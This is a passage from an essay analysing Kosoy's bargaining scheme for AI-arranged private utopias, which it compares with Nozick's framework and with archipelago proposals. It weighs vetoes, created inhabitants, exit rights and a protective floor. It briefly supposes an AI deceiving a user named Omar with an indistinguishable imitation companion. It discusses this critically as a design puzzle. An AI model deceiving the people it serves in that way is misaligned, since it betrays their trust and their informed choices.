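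One case he mentions is *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Supporters of such limits doubted that a baker who needed the wages had much choice about the hours. Erin's freedom to refuse likewise depends on what else she has. If the first bargain has already given her as much of everything as she can use, more star systems are worth nothing to her, and the nine may have nothing to offer that she wants. If it has left her short of something important, she may agree in exchange for very little. If private utopias are as good for their owners as Kosoy expects, few people would need to make such a trade.

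An equal split also favours the larger side. If eight billion opponents each gain 1 from a ban, the surplus is just under eight billion and each person's share is just under 1. Erin therefore receives about 7 for something worth eight billion to the buyers combined. She would be better off by her own preferences, but a seller in an ordinary market who knew how much the buyers wanted it would ask for far more.

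The AI reads her utility function, calculates that she would gain from the trade, and carries it out without her signing anything. If she would hate being bought off, an accurate utility function includes this and raises the compensation she requires. If the AI has missed it, she loses the practice without having been asked. Asking her first would be a simple safeguard, but the procedure doesn't include it. The settlement may also be permanent, so terms she would accept today could bind her forever. Mill thought that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should have no force, partly because whoever signs it gives up all later choices.

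The example of the hated man makes this harder to accept. The million people who would enjoy his mistreatment gain 0.01 each, or 10,000 in total, while he loses 10. They could compensate him by paying only about 0.00001 each. He could hardly enjoy the payment himself, because the mistreatment is as bad for him as death, but he might accept it for his children. By his own preferences he would then be about 0.01 better off. Someone who finds this sale appalling has to make some vetoes impossible to sell, even when the holder wants to.

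Payments also reward people for having offensive tastes. Suppose Frank takes Erin's place in the example but barely enjoys the practice, so he would lose only 0.1 from a ban. The surplus is then 9 − 0.1 = 8.9, and each person's share is 0.89. Frank ends up with 10.89, more than Erin got for giving up something she loved. If he had never acquired the taste, all ten people would have had 10, but now the other nine have 9.89 each. People therefore gain the most from having a weak taste for something that others can't stand.

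This works only if people can change their tastes before the AI reads them. The AI could instead learn their preferences from what they did before they heard of the procedure, as Kosoy suggested in response to the problem of lying.

Payments also change how people would lie. Erin would still exaggerate, because if she claimed she would lose 8 from a ban rather than 6, she would receive 8.1 and end up with 12.1. But her opponents would now understate their distaste, because people who seem to care less pay less. If each of the nine claimed to lose only 0.6 from the practice, the AI would calculate their total gain from a ban as 5.4, less than Erin's loss of 6. It would then allow the practice, and all ten would miss a trade they wanted.

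### Two readers and two copies of the book

This procedure is simple to apply to the Prude and the Lewd, although neither Kosoy nor Sen did so. Suppose there are two copies of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and each man scores the four outcomes from 3 for his favourite to 0 for his least favourite.

| Outcome | Lewd | Prude | Lewd, denosed | Prude, denosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both read it | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
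| Only the Prude reads it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the Lewd reads it | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither reads it | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The denosed Lewd imagines that the Prude is reading the book, whatever the Prude really does, so he cares only about reading it himself. The denosed Prude imagines that the Lewd isn't reading the book, and cares only about not reading it himself. The first bargain gives them both what they want, so only the Lewd reads it.

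Under their original scores, this outcome is worth 1 to each man. Both prefer that only the Prude read, and with these numbers that outcome is the Nash solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to the second bargain. The two principles that clashed in Sen's theorem apply one after the other. First, each man's choice about his own reading sets the starting point, and then their shared preference overrides it.

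In the account quoted by Crooked Timber, the two men agree to the same result because of how strongly they feel. Sen's complaint that this result is illiberal therefore applies to the second bargain too. The procedure guarantees the Prude an outcome he prefers to what would happen if each man acted on his own, but he still reads a book he dislikes to keep it from someone else.

The same two steps help Alice and Bob, whose private utopias each contain something that repels the other. If each objects to the thing itself, not just to knowing about it, the first bargain leaves them at 7 each and the second raises each to 9.

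### When there is only one copy

The procedure can fail if the men have to share a single copy, so that they can't both read it. Suppose the AI lets each man imagine only combinations that are possible:

- If the Lewd reads, the Prude can't, so the best the Lewd can imagine is "only the Lewd", worth 1. If he doesn't read, he can imagine that the Prude has the book, which is worth 2. He therefore prefers not to read.
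- If the Prude reads, the outcome is worth 2 to him. If he doesn't, he can imagine that nobody has the book, which is worth 3. He also prefers not to read.

The first bargain leaves the book on the shelf. The Lewd has gone without it for the sake of a reader who exists only in his denosed utility function. Under the original scores, this outcome is worth 0 to the Lewd and 3 to the Prude. It is the Prude's favourite outcome and he can refuse any change, so the second bargain can't alter it unless the Lewd can compensate him. The procedure therefore prevents the Lewd from reading a book that he wants to read and nobody else is using, which is exactly the kind of choice an own-life veto should protect.

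This happens because Kosoy's formula assumes that each user's experiences can vary independently of everyone else's, which is true with two copies but not with one. The AI could let the Lewd imagine the impossible outcome in which both men read the single copy, and would then reach the same result as with two copies. But it would need to know how people rank outcomes that can't happen. Those rankings are easy to learn when only a second copy of a book is missing, but much harder when one person wants a shared life and the other doesn't.

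Suppose Omar wants to live with Nina, who doesn't want to live with him. He values living together at 10 and living apart at 4, while she values them at 4 and 10. Living with Nina is part of Omar's own experience, so denosing keeps his wish and removes only his preferences about how she feels. If the AI can only put them together or keep them apart, both bargaining solutions give a 50 per cent chance of each, so Nina can't veto living with Omar.

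An AI that could deceive Omar might avoid this by giving him a companion he couldn't distinguish from Nina while the real Nina lived elsewhere. This would count as success under his denosed utility function, which is evaluated as if Nina were wherever he wants her. His real preferences would count again in the second bargain, so if he would rather be alone than deceived, the AI could tell him the truth without making Nina worse off.

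Gibbard's example of the two shirts gives a strange result even without a shortage or a deception. The conformist imagines that the other person will match, and slightly prefers matching in white. The non-conformist imagines that the conformist will wear the other colour, and also slightly prefers white. The first bargain therefore puts both in white. This is the conformist's favourite outcome, so the second bargain can't change it. If the conformist had slightly preferred matching in blue, the first bargain would have produced the non-conformist's favourite outcome instead. A slight preference about colour decides who gets their favourite outcome, because each imagines that the other has already given way.

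### Copies of other users

A participant in the 2021 exchange made an objection to denosing, the first of several, that applies to Omar's imitation companion. Someone may want to experience another person's suffering in every detail. If the experience is detailed enough, the AI may have to run a copy of the victim's mind to produce it. The victim's suffering is then part of someone else's experience, and the formula can't hold one fixed while it varies the other.

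The critic saw two ways to treat the copy, each bad for someone. If the AI lets a sadist choose everything in his own experience, the copy suffers. The second bargain then starts from this outcome, so the real victim may be horrified but can't stop it unless the sadist agrees. If the AI instead treats the copy as a user with wishes of its own, the sadist gets something he hates. Someone who wanted to experience Hitler suffering would experience Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true. The AI would then have rejected the sadist's wish about his own experience, which the first bargain was supposed to leave to him, though this may seem acceptable because he is a sadist. The critic doubted that anything like denosing could avoid the choice between these two outcomes.

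Kosoy replied that a rigorous solution would probably need a version of *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a mathematical theory she had worked on. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the theory as starting from the view that something exists if a particular computation runs anywhere in the universe, in any way. The calculation 7 × 9 runs if the universe's physical history allows only one answer to it, for example because someone used a calculator or arranged 63 objects in seven rows of nine. Likewise, a person's response to an event has run if that history fixes exactly what the response is. A copy of Steve inside another user's experience would then count as Steve's mind running, just as the activity in his own brain would.

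Kosoy was cautiously optimistic that this theory would allow a better denosing operator. Under this operator, each user's denosed preferences could not depend on whether other users' minds run or what they compute. If a man wanted to watch Steve suffer, looking at almost anything would then satisfy his denosed preference without anyone running a copy of Steve, because the operator could interpret whatever he saw as a simulation of Steve.

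At the time, the theory had a flaw that was especially bad for this purpose. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* explains that an agent following it must act as if its utility function never gave any event a negative value. This *monotonicity principle* conflicts with the intuition that creating people who suffer is actively bad. Such agents plan for the worst case, and the old theory always allowed the possibility that every computation was already running. In the worst case, a suffering copy of Steve therefore existed whatever the agent did, so the agent had no reason to avoid making one. Kosoy admitted that this created bigger problems than those she wanted to solve.

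*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents new definitions that remove the principle. Roughly, the new version assumes that a computation doesn't run unless something about the physical world requires it to. If this works, it meets the condition Kosoy's reply depended on. Someone would still have to construct the operator and show that it protects people like Steve. Kosoy also thinks part of the old principle remains true, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. An AI might therefore find it easier to avoid making copies than to assure Steve that none exists.

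To calculate the first bargain, the AI has to find what each user would most like other users to experience, which for a sadist includes agony. If the AI worked this out by simulating the victims in detail, it would cause the suffering that the procedure was designed to prevent. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* argues that a physicalist agent would avoid this because it cares about which minds run, whether in a human brain or inside the agent itself. It would use rough predictions when a full simulation might be harmful, since it can know that someone would hate an experience without working out exactly what the experience would be like.

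### Indirect wishes and changing minds

The critic then asked whether a user could get around Kosoy's proposed operator by describing the victim indirectly. For example, a man could want to experience Steve suffering in circumstances that give the man strong evidence that the victim really is Steve. He could also require that these circumstances result from the bargain itself. He never mentions the program that makes up Steve's mind, but satisfying his wish seems to require running it.

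Whether this works depends on whether the AI may deceive him. If it may, it can show him false evidence, and his denosed preferences will be applied as if that evidence were true. If the AI must be honest, evidence strong enough to satisfy him will exist only if Steve's mind really is suffering. Blocking every indirect description would also block harmless wishes. For example, someone who wants to meet an old friend wants good evidence that it really is the friend. The critic pointed out that the second bargain could still arrange such meetings, because it excludes nothing, so the problem affects only the search for a fair starting point.

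The critic also imagined a man who is tired of living and thinks that another user deserves to suffer. He asks the AI to turn him into a suffering copy of that user, or to make ten billion copies of himself first and then convert them all. At least his own transformation counts as his own experience under the formula, so he gets to decide on it under the first bargain. A rule against simulating living people without their consent would therefore have to cover gradual changes as well as copies made in one step.

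Minds could also contain other minds or merge with them. The critic suggested that a person's experience may already consist of the experiences of smaller parts, and that today's users may one day become parts of larger minds. Giving a user control over their own experience could then also give them control over minds inside it. Kosoy answered that only the person is a user, not the parts, and that nothing that happens to minds after the AI's launch changes this. This determines whose utility functions the AI uses, but not what the operator should do if two users merge. If Alice and Bob share all their experiences, the AI can't hold hers fixed while it varies his. The critic remained unsure about such cases.

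### Who should get the stronger operator

Ordinary denosing leaves preferences about *y* in the first bargain, so someone with extreme views about unobserved things can still block agreement. Suppose one user thinks a single suffering animal on an unvisited planet makes a future worse than everyone's death, while nearly everyone else wants planets with wild animals. Because the first bargain starts from everyone's death, this user can refuse every outcome with wild animals.

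Kosoy had considered leaving such people out of the bargain. For the two-stage procedure she suggested a milder treatment, *amplified denosing*, which lets the AI imagine that the unobserved things are also as the user would like:

the maximum, over all *x*′ and *y*′, of *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*′, *y*′)

Only the user's own experiences can then affect the score. Hana would score 10 in all four rows of her table, whether or not the forest survived. In the first bargain, the person who can't accept suffering animals would still have a say over his own life but not over the animals. His original preferences would count again in the second bargain, where he could no longer use everyone's death as the alternative.

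The AI can't treat everyone this way. If no user's score depended on *y*, the first bargain would have no basis for choosing one unobserved world over another, and the result might be terrible. The second bargain could improve that world only through changes that every user accepted, so a single person who liked it as it was could demand concessions in return for each improvement.

Someone therefore has to choose who gets the stronger operator. One possible rule is to apply it to anyone too willing to let the bargain fail and everyone die. The critic objected that this might remove the influence of altruists who worry about futures with enormous suffering. Kosoy was willing to apply it to *negative utilitarians*, who think that only reducing suffering matters, provided they would stick to this view when everyone's survival was at stake. She didn't think there were many such people.

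A lot could still be lost even though these people are few, because they could be the strongest defenders of created minds that have no say in the bargain. A rule based on willingness to let the bargain fail would also treat them the same as their opposites. One user may prefer everyone's death to a future in which someone tortures created minds, and another may prefer it to a future in which nobody does. The rule would give both the stronger operator. To treat them differently, the AI would have to judge what they want, and denosing was attractive partly because it avoided such judgments.

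## Separate worlds, and the people in them who did not choose

Kosoy's two bargains protect users from each other, but give no say to the people an AI creates to live in someone's private utopia. Most private utopias would need such people, because few owners would want to live alone forever. Political philosophers faced a similar problem when they designed societies made up of separate communities, and their main safeguard was to let anyone leave a community they disliked.

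### Communities that anyone may leave

Nozick described the best-known design, his framework for utopia, in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He starts with a thought experiment in which you can create a world by imagining it, and fill it with people who have never lived. But every rational inhabitant has the same power, so anyone who dislikes your world can leave for one of their own. Nozick calls a world an *association* if everyone may leave it, and an *east-berlin* if some people may not. An association is *stable* if no member can imagine another lasting association that they would rather join.

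Nozick argues that nobody could exploit the other members of a stable association. If you imagined a kingdom in which a thousand subjects worked for you, they could imagine the same kingdom without you, and they would all move there because they would be better off. The same applies to any group of members whom the rest would be better off without. Competition between communities also gets people better terms. If a doctor is worth 10 to a community that gives up 6 to have her, a rival community could offer 7, and further offers would push the amount towards 10.

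This doesn't prove that any association is stable. In one of Nozick's examples, a community of *n* people produces *n*² units of utility and divides them equally. Each member gets *n*, so everyone always prefers a larger community and nobody settles in one.

In the real world, people can't create neighbours by imagining them, so the framework consists of actual communities, which people may join if the members admit them and leave if they wish. Nozick would let these communities restrict books and sexual behaviour, and a commune could forbid any member to keep more than an equal share. A village could ban gay sex among its own members while the couple in the opening case lived somewhere else. Some villagers might be very unhappy just knowing about the couple, but Nozick denied that such unhappiness counts as harm.

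He accepted that some people would never support his framework. *Missionary utopians* hope to persuade everyone to live in one way but won't force them, so they can support the framework. *Imperialistic utopians* would use force, and will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them. The majority in the opening case are imperialistic utopians about gay sex, though they may be happy for people to differ about almost everything else.

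### Archipelagos

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas compared a liberal society to a group of islands, each with its own authority, whose inhabitants tolerate the other islands. He argued that people must be free to associate and therefore free to leave, but that no outside authority may force an association to treat its members by liberal standards. He accepted that some associations would be harsh, partly because he distrusted any central power strong enough to impose one idea of justice on all of them.

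The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives the centre a larger role in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He thinks individual freedom leaves some problems unsolved. A cigarette billboard, for example, can lead more people to smoke, even though it injures and robs nobody. Yet if a government may ban whatever does indirect harm, every group will claim that its opponents' way of life is harmful, and people will fight over which ways of life to allow. Alexander would let people who agree about such harms live together.

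In his story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community and lesbian separatists found another. People who want to lose weight found one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. A common government called UniGov has several jobs:

- It stops communities from invading each other.
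- It stops pollution that would harm other communities, such as carbon emissions.
- It stops communities from broadcasting to people who don't want to listen.
- It gives anyone who wants to leave a free journey to another community, and destroys any city that tries to hold them back.
- It enforces laws on raising children, and makes every child take a class about the other communities and how to reach them.
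- It may charge extra tax to people who benefit from an expensive service, such as schooling, and then move away to avoid paying for it.

Each of these jobs requires a decision that binds everyone. Islanders who disagree about carbon emissions still share one climate. The class for children may be what some parents moved away to avoid, so UniGov has to force outside information on a community that it otherwise shields from it. Alexander imagines islanders who are patriotic about UniGov because it lets them stay different, but that seems optimistic for parents who believe the class could damn their daughter.

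### One simulated world per person

Simulated worlds would remove some of these conflicts, because they don't share a climate or a border. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes giving each person a simulated universe instead of looking for a way to merge everyone's preferences. Yampolskiy assumes an AI can learn what one person values. It would then keep adjusting that person's universe to suit them, while robots looked after their body or a computer ran a copy of their mind. Users could be kings, slaves or villains, and could undo actions they regretted. They could also share a universe, but it would suit each person less well, so Yampolskiy recommends a "divorce" option.

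He claims that his proposal is "strictly superior" for every possible agent, except those who value having an AI serve other agents less well. Most people who object to private worlds fall under this exception, so the claim is true, at best, of people who don't object to them. The majority in the opening case want the couple's AI to serve the couple less well, by refusing them something they want. A woman who wants nobody tortured in any world also falls under the exception if some owners want to torture, because she wants their AIs to refuse them.

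Even people who want nothing to do with each other would depend on the same computers. Yampolskiy leaves open how to divide resources and how to guard "base reality", the physical world where the computers run. He expects base reality to be easier to secure once most people live elsewhere, but warns that users with extreme preferences might still attack it or other people's universes.

Dividing the resources could be just as contentious. Yampolskiy mentions copying a person at different points in life and giving each copy its own simulation. If someone makes 80 copies, one for each year of their life, the AI has to decide whether they get one share of computing power or 80. It can't just ask people what they want, because computing power is limited and everyone who wants a bigger world will ask for more.

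### Goods that people cannot have alone

Dai pointed out that people spend much of their lives competing for status, and wondered how this would work in isolated utopias. Kosoy replied that an owner could have any number of created companions. When Dai asked what her own utopia would contain, she answered tentatively, leaving bargaining aside, that many interesting things would happen there, some of them bad. Insofar as not everyone can have high status and an especially important role, she would be among those who do.

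Private worlds can satisfy everyone's wish to outrank others only by adding people. If a hundred users share a world and each wants to rank first of a hundred, 99 of them will be disappointed. They can all rank first if each has a separate world, but this takes 99 other inhabitants to rank below each user, or 9,900 in total.

Nozick didn't expect anyone to want a world of inferior beings who depended on them. He thought people gain more from living among equals whose talents differ from their own. This guess about psychology may be true of most people, but Yampolskiy expects some users to want to be kings, and a few of them could create an enormous number of subjects.

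An audience is hard to manufacture for a different reason. A comedian wants people to laugh because her jokes are funny, so they must be free not to laugh. If an AI creates people who laugh at everything, she can't tell from their laughter whether her jokes are funny. The AI could instead create people with tastes of their own, but they may not come to her shows.

The same freedom means some people will lose company they badly want. Suppose a grown daughter moves to another world and her parents want her back. An own-life veto lets her refuse, and her parents are left with at most an imitation of her, like the companion an AI might give Omar in place of Nina.

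Private worlds can also break up a shared culture without anyone meaning to. Suppose 100 people speak a language, and each gains 1 from every other speaker, so each gets 99. A private world would be worth 100 to each of 45 speakers and 60 to each of the other 55. The 45 leave and gain 1 each. The remaining 55 now get only 54 each, so they leave too and get 60. The departure of the first 45 has left each of them 39 worse off than they were at the start.

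An AI could create new speakers to replace the 45, provided the others didn't mind having neighbours made by an AI. It would also matter whether the new speakers minded having been made by one. Another way to keep a culture together is to make leaving difficult. Medieval villagers had close communities partly because they had nowhere else to go, and some religious groups hold together in modern cities partly because members would lose so much by leaving.

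### Members who find it hard to leave

In the thought experiment, we can infer that people who stay in a world prefer it to any lasting alternative they can imagine. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, objects that this inference fails in the real world when people would lose something important by leaving or when someone prevents them from leaving. Suppose a woman values her life in a strict community at 4 and would value life in the next community at 8. If she leaves, she will never see her mother again, which she counts as a loss of 5. Leaving is therefore worth only 3 to her, so she stays. The community may look stable even if all its members are in her position.

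An AI could make leaving easier for the daughter by providing transport, a new home and an interpreter, but it couldn't restore her relationship with her mother. Alexander forbids even the slightest coercion against people who want to leave. If the mother refused to speak to her daughter afterwards, though, she would only be choosing her own company, as everyone else in the archipelago may, but the prospect of that would still keep her daughter at home.

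The philosopher Leslie Green wrote about what he called *internal minorities*, such as gay members of a conservative religious group. He argued that if the group deserves protection from the majority around it, its own minorities deserve protection from the group. He also argued that being able to leave a religion or culture does not show that those who stay do so voluntarily, because leaving is so hard.

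The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that a right of exit often does least for those who need it most. Girls in patriarchal groups may get less schooling than their brothers, marry younger and grow up expecting to obey, which makes them less able to leave and less likely to think of it. She also thought it unfair to make a woman choose between her culture and decent treatment.

Nozick saw part of this problem. He noted that telling someone not to join a community is a better answer to a complaint than telling them to leave, because a person who has lived there for years has friends and roots. He suggested that new members could insist on a contract requiring the community to compensate them if it later changed in ways they disliked. This helps adults who join, but not children born there, who have signed nothing. Nozick thought that children must somehow learn about the alternatives,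 but he left open how this would happen in a strict community, which might not want them to hear about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

UniGov's class favours the child, but Alexander concedes that there is no perfect solution, because a child may be too young to understand that escape is possible or may feel that leaving would betray the family. A child who has learned to distrust outsiders may also distrust the teacher.

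Even the owner of a private world could lose the ability to leave. Yampolskiy suggests that users should probably forget they live in a simulation, so that they don't feel that nothing around them is real. A user who has forgotten can't ask to leave. The AI would have to decide when to remind them, which would give it considerable power over someone whose wishes it was meant to follow.

### People made to order

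Kosoy's ban on simulating living people without their consent doesn't protect new people. An owner could still create the low-status crowd that Dai feared, or an enemy to punish who resembles nobody alive. Kosoy thought a future with such crowds would still be far better than one full of paperclips.

A right to leave may give created people no protection, because whoever creates them can also choose what they want. Nozick noticed in 1974 that you could imagine inhabitants who are "abject slaves" and want nothing more than to live in your world. They would never leave, even if they could get better terms in another world. He therefore added a rule that nobody may imagine a world from which it follows that its inhabitants most want to live there, or most want to live with a certain person and do whatever that person says.

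Instead of stating that his subjects love serving him, someone who imagines himself king might give them a childhood that he knows will make them love it. Nozick forbade this too, but only where the imaginer knows what the childhood will produce, since nobody can exploit an effect they don't know about. A very capable AI would probably know what almost any mind it made would want, so if it followed the rule strictly, it could hardly create anyone who was sure to feel at home.

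Bader suggests that the thought experiment would be simpler if its populations were random. An AI could do this in practice by generating inhabitants at random and letting them leave. A kind owner would lose little, because some newcomers would probably enjoy the owner's company, but a tyrant would soon have no subjects. However, this policy departs from the idea of a private utopia, which an AI arranges to suit the owner.

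Yampolskiy also mentions that the other inhabitants could be *philosophical zombies*, which would behave exactly like people but have no experiences, so there would be no victims. Philosophers disagree about whether such beings are possible, and there is no accepted test for telling them apart from people who feel. Some owners would refuse them, because someone who wants to punish an enemy usually wants the enemy to suffer. Yampolskiy counts it as an advantage that if one universe's AI failed, the damage would affect only that universe and its virtual inhabitants, but this is reassuring only if those inhabitants feel nothing.

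Users who care about created people could try to protect them in the bargain. Suppose an owner values his world at 10 if his servants really feel humiliated, and at 9 if they are zombies who only seem to. Every other user values the outcome at 9.9 if the servants really feel humiliated, and at 10 if they don't. Everyone values death at 0. Denosing doesn't remove the other users' concern, because the servants aren't users and no user observes what they feel.

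Let *p* be the probability that the servants are real. The owner expects 9 + *p*, and each of the others expects 10 − 0.1*p*. Under the Nash solution, twelve concerned users are enough to reduce *p* to zero. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes the two amounts equal, so *p* is 10/11, or about 91 per cent, even if billions of people object.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution protects this owner just as it protected Erin from her nine opponents. Unlike Erin's practice, his has victims, but the bargain doesn't include their utility functions, so the rule treats the two cases alike. If payments were possible, the others could pay him to accept zombies, but then anyone could demand money by asking for real servants.

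The servants can have a complaint against their owner even if their lives are worth living and they would not exist had he wanted something else. Nobody would accept that defence from parents who had enslaved their child. But the comparison with parents also counts against banning the creation of people altogether, because we let parents have children who cannot consent to being born and will certainly have some bad days.

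### Who counts as a user

Kosoy counts only people alive when the AI launches as users, for two reasons. The first is that the AI can observe only existing people, and can reliably identify whose preferences to follow only among them. The second is that launching the AI requires support only from existing people. She adds that if they want future people to live well, their utility functions already include that wish.

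The argument from access is strongest as a reason to exclude people not yet born, because an AI that served them would partly choose whom to serve by deciding who came into existence. But it doesn't justify excluding animals alive when the AI is launched, which the AI could observe as easily as it observes people, or any digital minds that already existed.

The argument from support excludes animals, which aren't sponsoring the project and won't get angry at people who take over the world without consulting them. Yudkowsky makes much the same point on Arbital. Unfortunately, the argument also excludes many humans, because nobody needs the support of a baby, a prisoner or a poor farmer to launch an AI. If support were the only test, the AI would count only the wishes of people who could stop the project. Some people who discuss CEV expect heads of state and AI company employees to get most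 of the weight in any real bargain. Defenders of equal weight for every living human reply that it is the most obvious rule for rivals to agree on. Once one group adds animals, others may want to add their ancestors or their god.

Leaving animals out would matter less if users reliably cared about them. Factory farming is evidence that they don't, because people cause animals enormous suffering to get cheaper and tastier food. An AI could offer the same taste without the animal, though, and most people don't want to hurt chickens. Some users might still put wild animals on other planets because they love nature, without thinking much about how many would starve. An AI might also run detailed simulations of history or evolution for research, and these could contain minds that suffer.

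One proposed variant of CEV would directly take into account the interests of all sentient beings. Its defenders ask us to imagine an AI that extrapolated only men's wishes. On reflection, those men might want women to count equally, but few women would be happy to rely on that. The analogy is good for beings who can suffer, but it is much harder to say what a chicken would want if it knew more and had thought longer.

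A better reason not to give created people votes is that, if each became a user with an equal say, one owner could create ten billion loyal supporters and outvote the eight billion people who were there first. This objection doesn't apply to protecting created people from mistreatment, because a rule against torturing them gives their creator no extra power.

A participant in the 2021 exchange asked what would happen if 90 per cent of users wanted to include later generations in the bargain as equals, but the other 10 per cent would agree only if they kept their own power. Kosoy answered that the 10 per cent would keep roughly 10 per cent of the power for ever. She thought this was acceptable in return for their support, and doubted that any alternative would avoid even bigger problems.

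The critic feared that the share of power held by people who refuse to pass it on would grow. This could happen if those willing to share passed all their power to the next generation, and a tenth of each new generation then refused to do the same.

| Generation | Power that people have refused to share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent |
| 2 | 19 per cent |
| 10 | 65 per cent |
| 22 | 90 per cent |

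The critic later decided that this was probably not a problem for Kosoy's proposal, in which users bargain only once. If some way of preventing the drift suits all the users, their single bargain should include it. If the 10 per cent won't accept any way of preventing it, building one in beforehand would lose their support as well. This is a reasonable answer for someone who cares about getting the AI launched, but it doesn't help the later generations, who get whatever power the first users agree to give them.

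### A common floor

A common floor would protect inhabitants without giving them votes. It is a list of things that nobody may do to any sentient being in any world. Kosoy set limits of this kind for her own utopia, where bad things could happen but true death, eternal torture and permanently crippling someone's mind were over the line. She was describing what she would like, not proposing a law for other people's worlds. A floor that also dealt with the problems above might contain these rules:

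- Nobody may cause a being severe suffering that it would stop if it could.
- Nobody may kill an inhabitant who wants to go on living, or switch one off.
- Nobody may create a person in order for that person to want servitude.
- Every inhabitant able to understand the choice must learn about other worlds and have a way to reach one.
- Whoever creates people must set aside enough of their own share for those people to live on if they leave.

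The last rule would stop owners from using created people to claim more of the universe. It would also make keeping many subjects require a lot of resources, since an owner who created a million people would have to provide for each of them in case they left.

The floor of protections needn't be as strict for users as for the people they create. Some users will want danger or hardship, and Nozick would even let an adult sell himself into slavery. But he added that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody else may choose for them. So a user could waive a protection that a created person could not, because the creator may have designed that person to waive it.

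Bargaining doesn't reliably produce a floor. In the example of the humiliated servants, the owner got real victims with a probability of 91 per cent under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The AI's builders would probably have to impose the floor before bargaining began, and that owner would lose 1 unit out of 10. Most people would lose nothing, so the floor seems compatible with Kosoy's condition that the vast majority find the settlement acceptable.

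Enforcing a rule to protect people who did not choose their world would end the privacy of private worlds. UniGov can wait for people to reach one of its embassies, but someone who has learned to love servitude will never go to one, so the AI would have to inspect every world. It might keep what it saw to itself unless it found a violation, but it would still need to know which inhabitants can suffer. It could forbid harmless game characters if its test were too broad, or miss victims if the test were too narrow. Nozick had nothing special to add on how to control a central authority strong enough to enforce his framework. But he wanted to leave room to improve the framework's details, and an AI's inspectors would need the same room because their first test for suffering is likely to be wrong somewhere.

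A floor also brings back a limited veto over others. If the owner wants to humiliate his servants in his own world, people who will never meet him forbid it. Defenders of the floor can say that the veto belongs to the servants and that the AI only uses it on their behalf, but existing people will still decide which beings have this veto and what it covers.

The majority in the opening case could try to use the same power by arguing that growing up in a world that permits gay sex harms a created person, because it endangers the person's soul. Alexander warned that this happens whenever indirect harm can justify a ban. The floor is harder to expand in this way if it forbids only what the inhabitants themselves object to, or would object to if nobody had shaped them to accept it. A gay man in a private utopia doesn't object to his own life, so the majority would have to argue that his creator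 shaped him to accept it. They could make that argument about anyone an AI had created, including a man created to share their own beliefs.

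## People who care about what happens far away

A common floor would protect created people only if someone insisted on it, most likely people who care about strangers they will never meet. Private utopias offer these people less than they offer most others. A woman who wants suffering to end everywhere, for example, would get a pleasant world of her own but no say over the rest.

The objection on her behalf has three premises:

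1. Some people value outcomes wherever they occur, including places they will never see or hear about.
2. Their wishes are moral convictions, which differ from tastes about how the neighbours live.
3. A settlement that ignores these convictions isn't neutral, because it gives people who want a pleasant life nearly everything they want and people who want a better world very little.

Kosoy doubts that many people care about distant outcomes, though she doesn't deny that some do. She also doubts that most of them care as much as they say.

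One way to tell convictions from tastes is to imagine a pill that stops people minding something. A man who hates the smell of his neighbour's cooking would happily take it. An opponent of slavery would refuse, because the slaves would be no better off. Many people in the majority that wants gay sex to happen nowhere would refuse for a similar reason. Their wish is also a moral conviction, so a rule that counted all convictions would count theirs. Ord (2015) points out in *Moral Trade* that economists put moral and self-interested preferences into one set without distinguishing them.

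The claim about neutrality is correct, but it also applies to every alternative. If the woman's wish gives her some power over what happens in other people's worlds, the majority's wish gives them the same power over the couple. No rule can satisfy both someone who wants a practice to exist nowhere and someone who wants to take part in it. Kosoy's two bargains also leave out fewer wishes than the objection suggests, because wishes about things that no user experiences count from the start, and wishes about other users count in the second bargain.

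### The abolitionist

Suppose a woman in Manchester in 1850 wants slavery to end in Alabama, where she will never go. Her wish is a preference about others, so a rule that excludes all such preferences excludes hers, along with that of a man who wants other people to stop having gay sex because it disgusts him. Almost everyone today would want to treat the two differently, and there are several possible reasons.

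The most obvious difference is that slavery has victims. If the woman learned that the workers on one plantation earned wages, knew what other work was available and could leave whenever they liked, she would lose most of her objection to it. The disgusted man already knows that the couple are happy together, and it makes no difference to him. Her wish depends on what the people involved want, while his overrides it. Someone who shared neither person's morality could still see this difference.

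However, people disagree about who can be a victim. Ord mentions that some people consider abortion the moral equivalent of murder while others consider it a right, and that people disagree similarly about eating meat. A foetus or a chicken can't tell us whether it objects. Many slaveholders denied that their slaves' objections mattered, so the test would not have persuaded them.

Another possible difference is that the abolitionist can give reasons. This separates her from a man who can only say that the thought of gay sex makes him feel sick, but not from someone who believes that gay sex endangers people's souls, because he has reasons too. Many abolitionists argued from the Bible, and so did many defenders of slavery.

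We favour the abolitionist partly because we agree with her, since deciding whose objections matter is itself a moral judgment. But once we have made that judgment, the test is whether the people involved would stop the practice if they could, and the answer will sometimes go against our own convictions. Someone who finds boxing degrading, for example, would have to leave willing boxers alone.

The abolitionist's wish, like the wish that nobody be tortured, matters most when the victims aren't users. If the slaves are users, a veto over their own lives would free them even if most voters approved of slavery.

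### Linear and logarithmic value

Dai's worry about waste would remain even if no private world contained a victim. He guessed that private utopias are about midway between a future filled with paperclips and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the value by the same amount. He guessed that they are almost indistinguishable from the paperclip future on a linear scale, where each step adds the same amount.

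Suppose we measure value by the number of happy lives. Ten billion owners each have a world with ten billion happy inhabitants, which makes 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ lives. Suppose also that the best use of the universe's resources would produce 10⁴⁰ equally happy lives. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so the paperclip outcome appears in the table as one life.

| Outcome | Happy lives | Position on the logarithmic scale | Position on the linear scale |
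|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 1 | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Private utopias | 10²⁰ | 50 per cent | 10⁻¹⁸ per cent |
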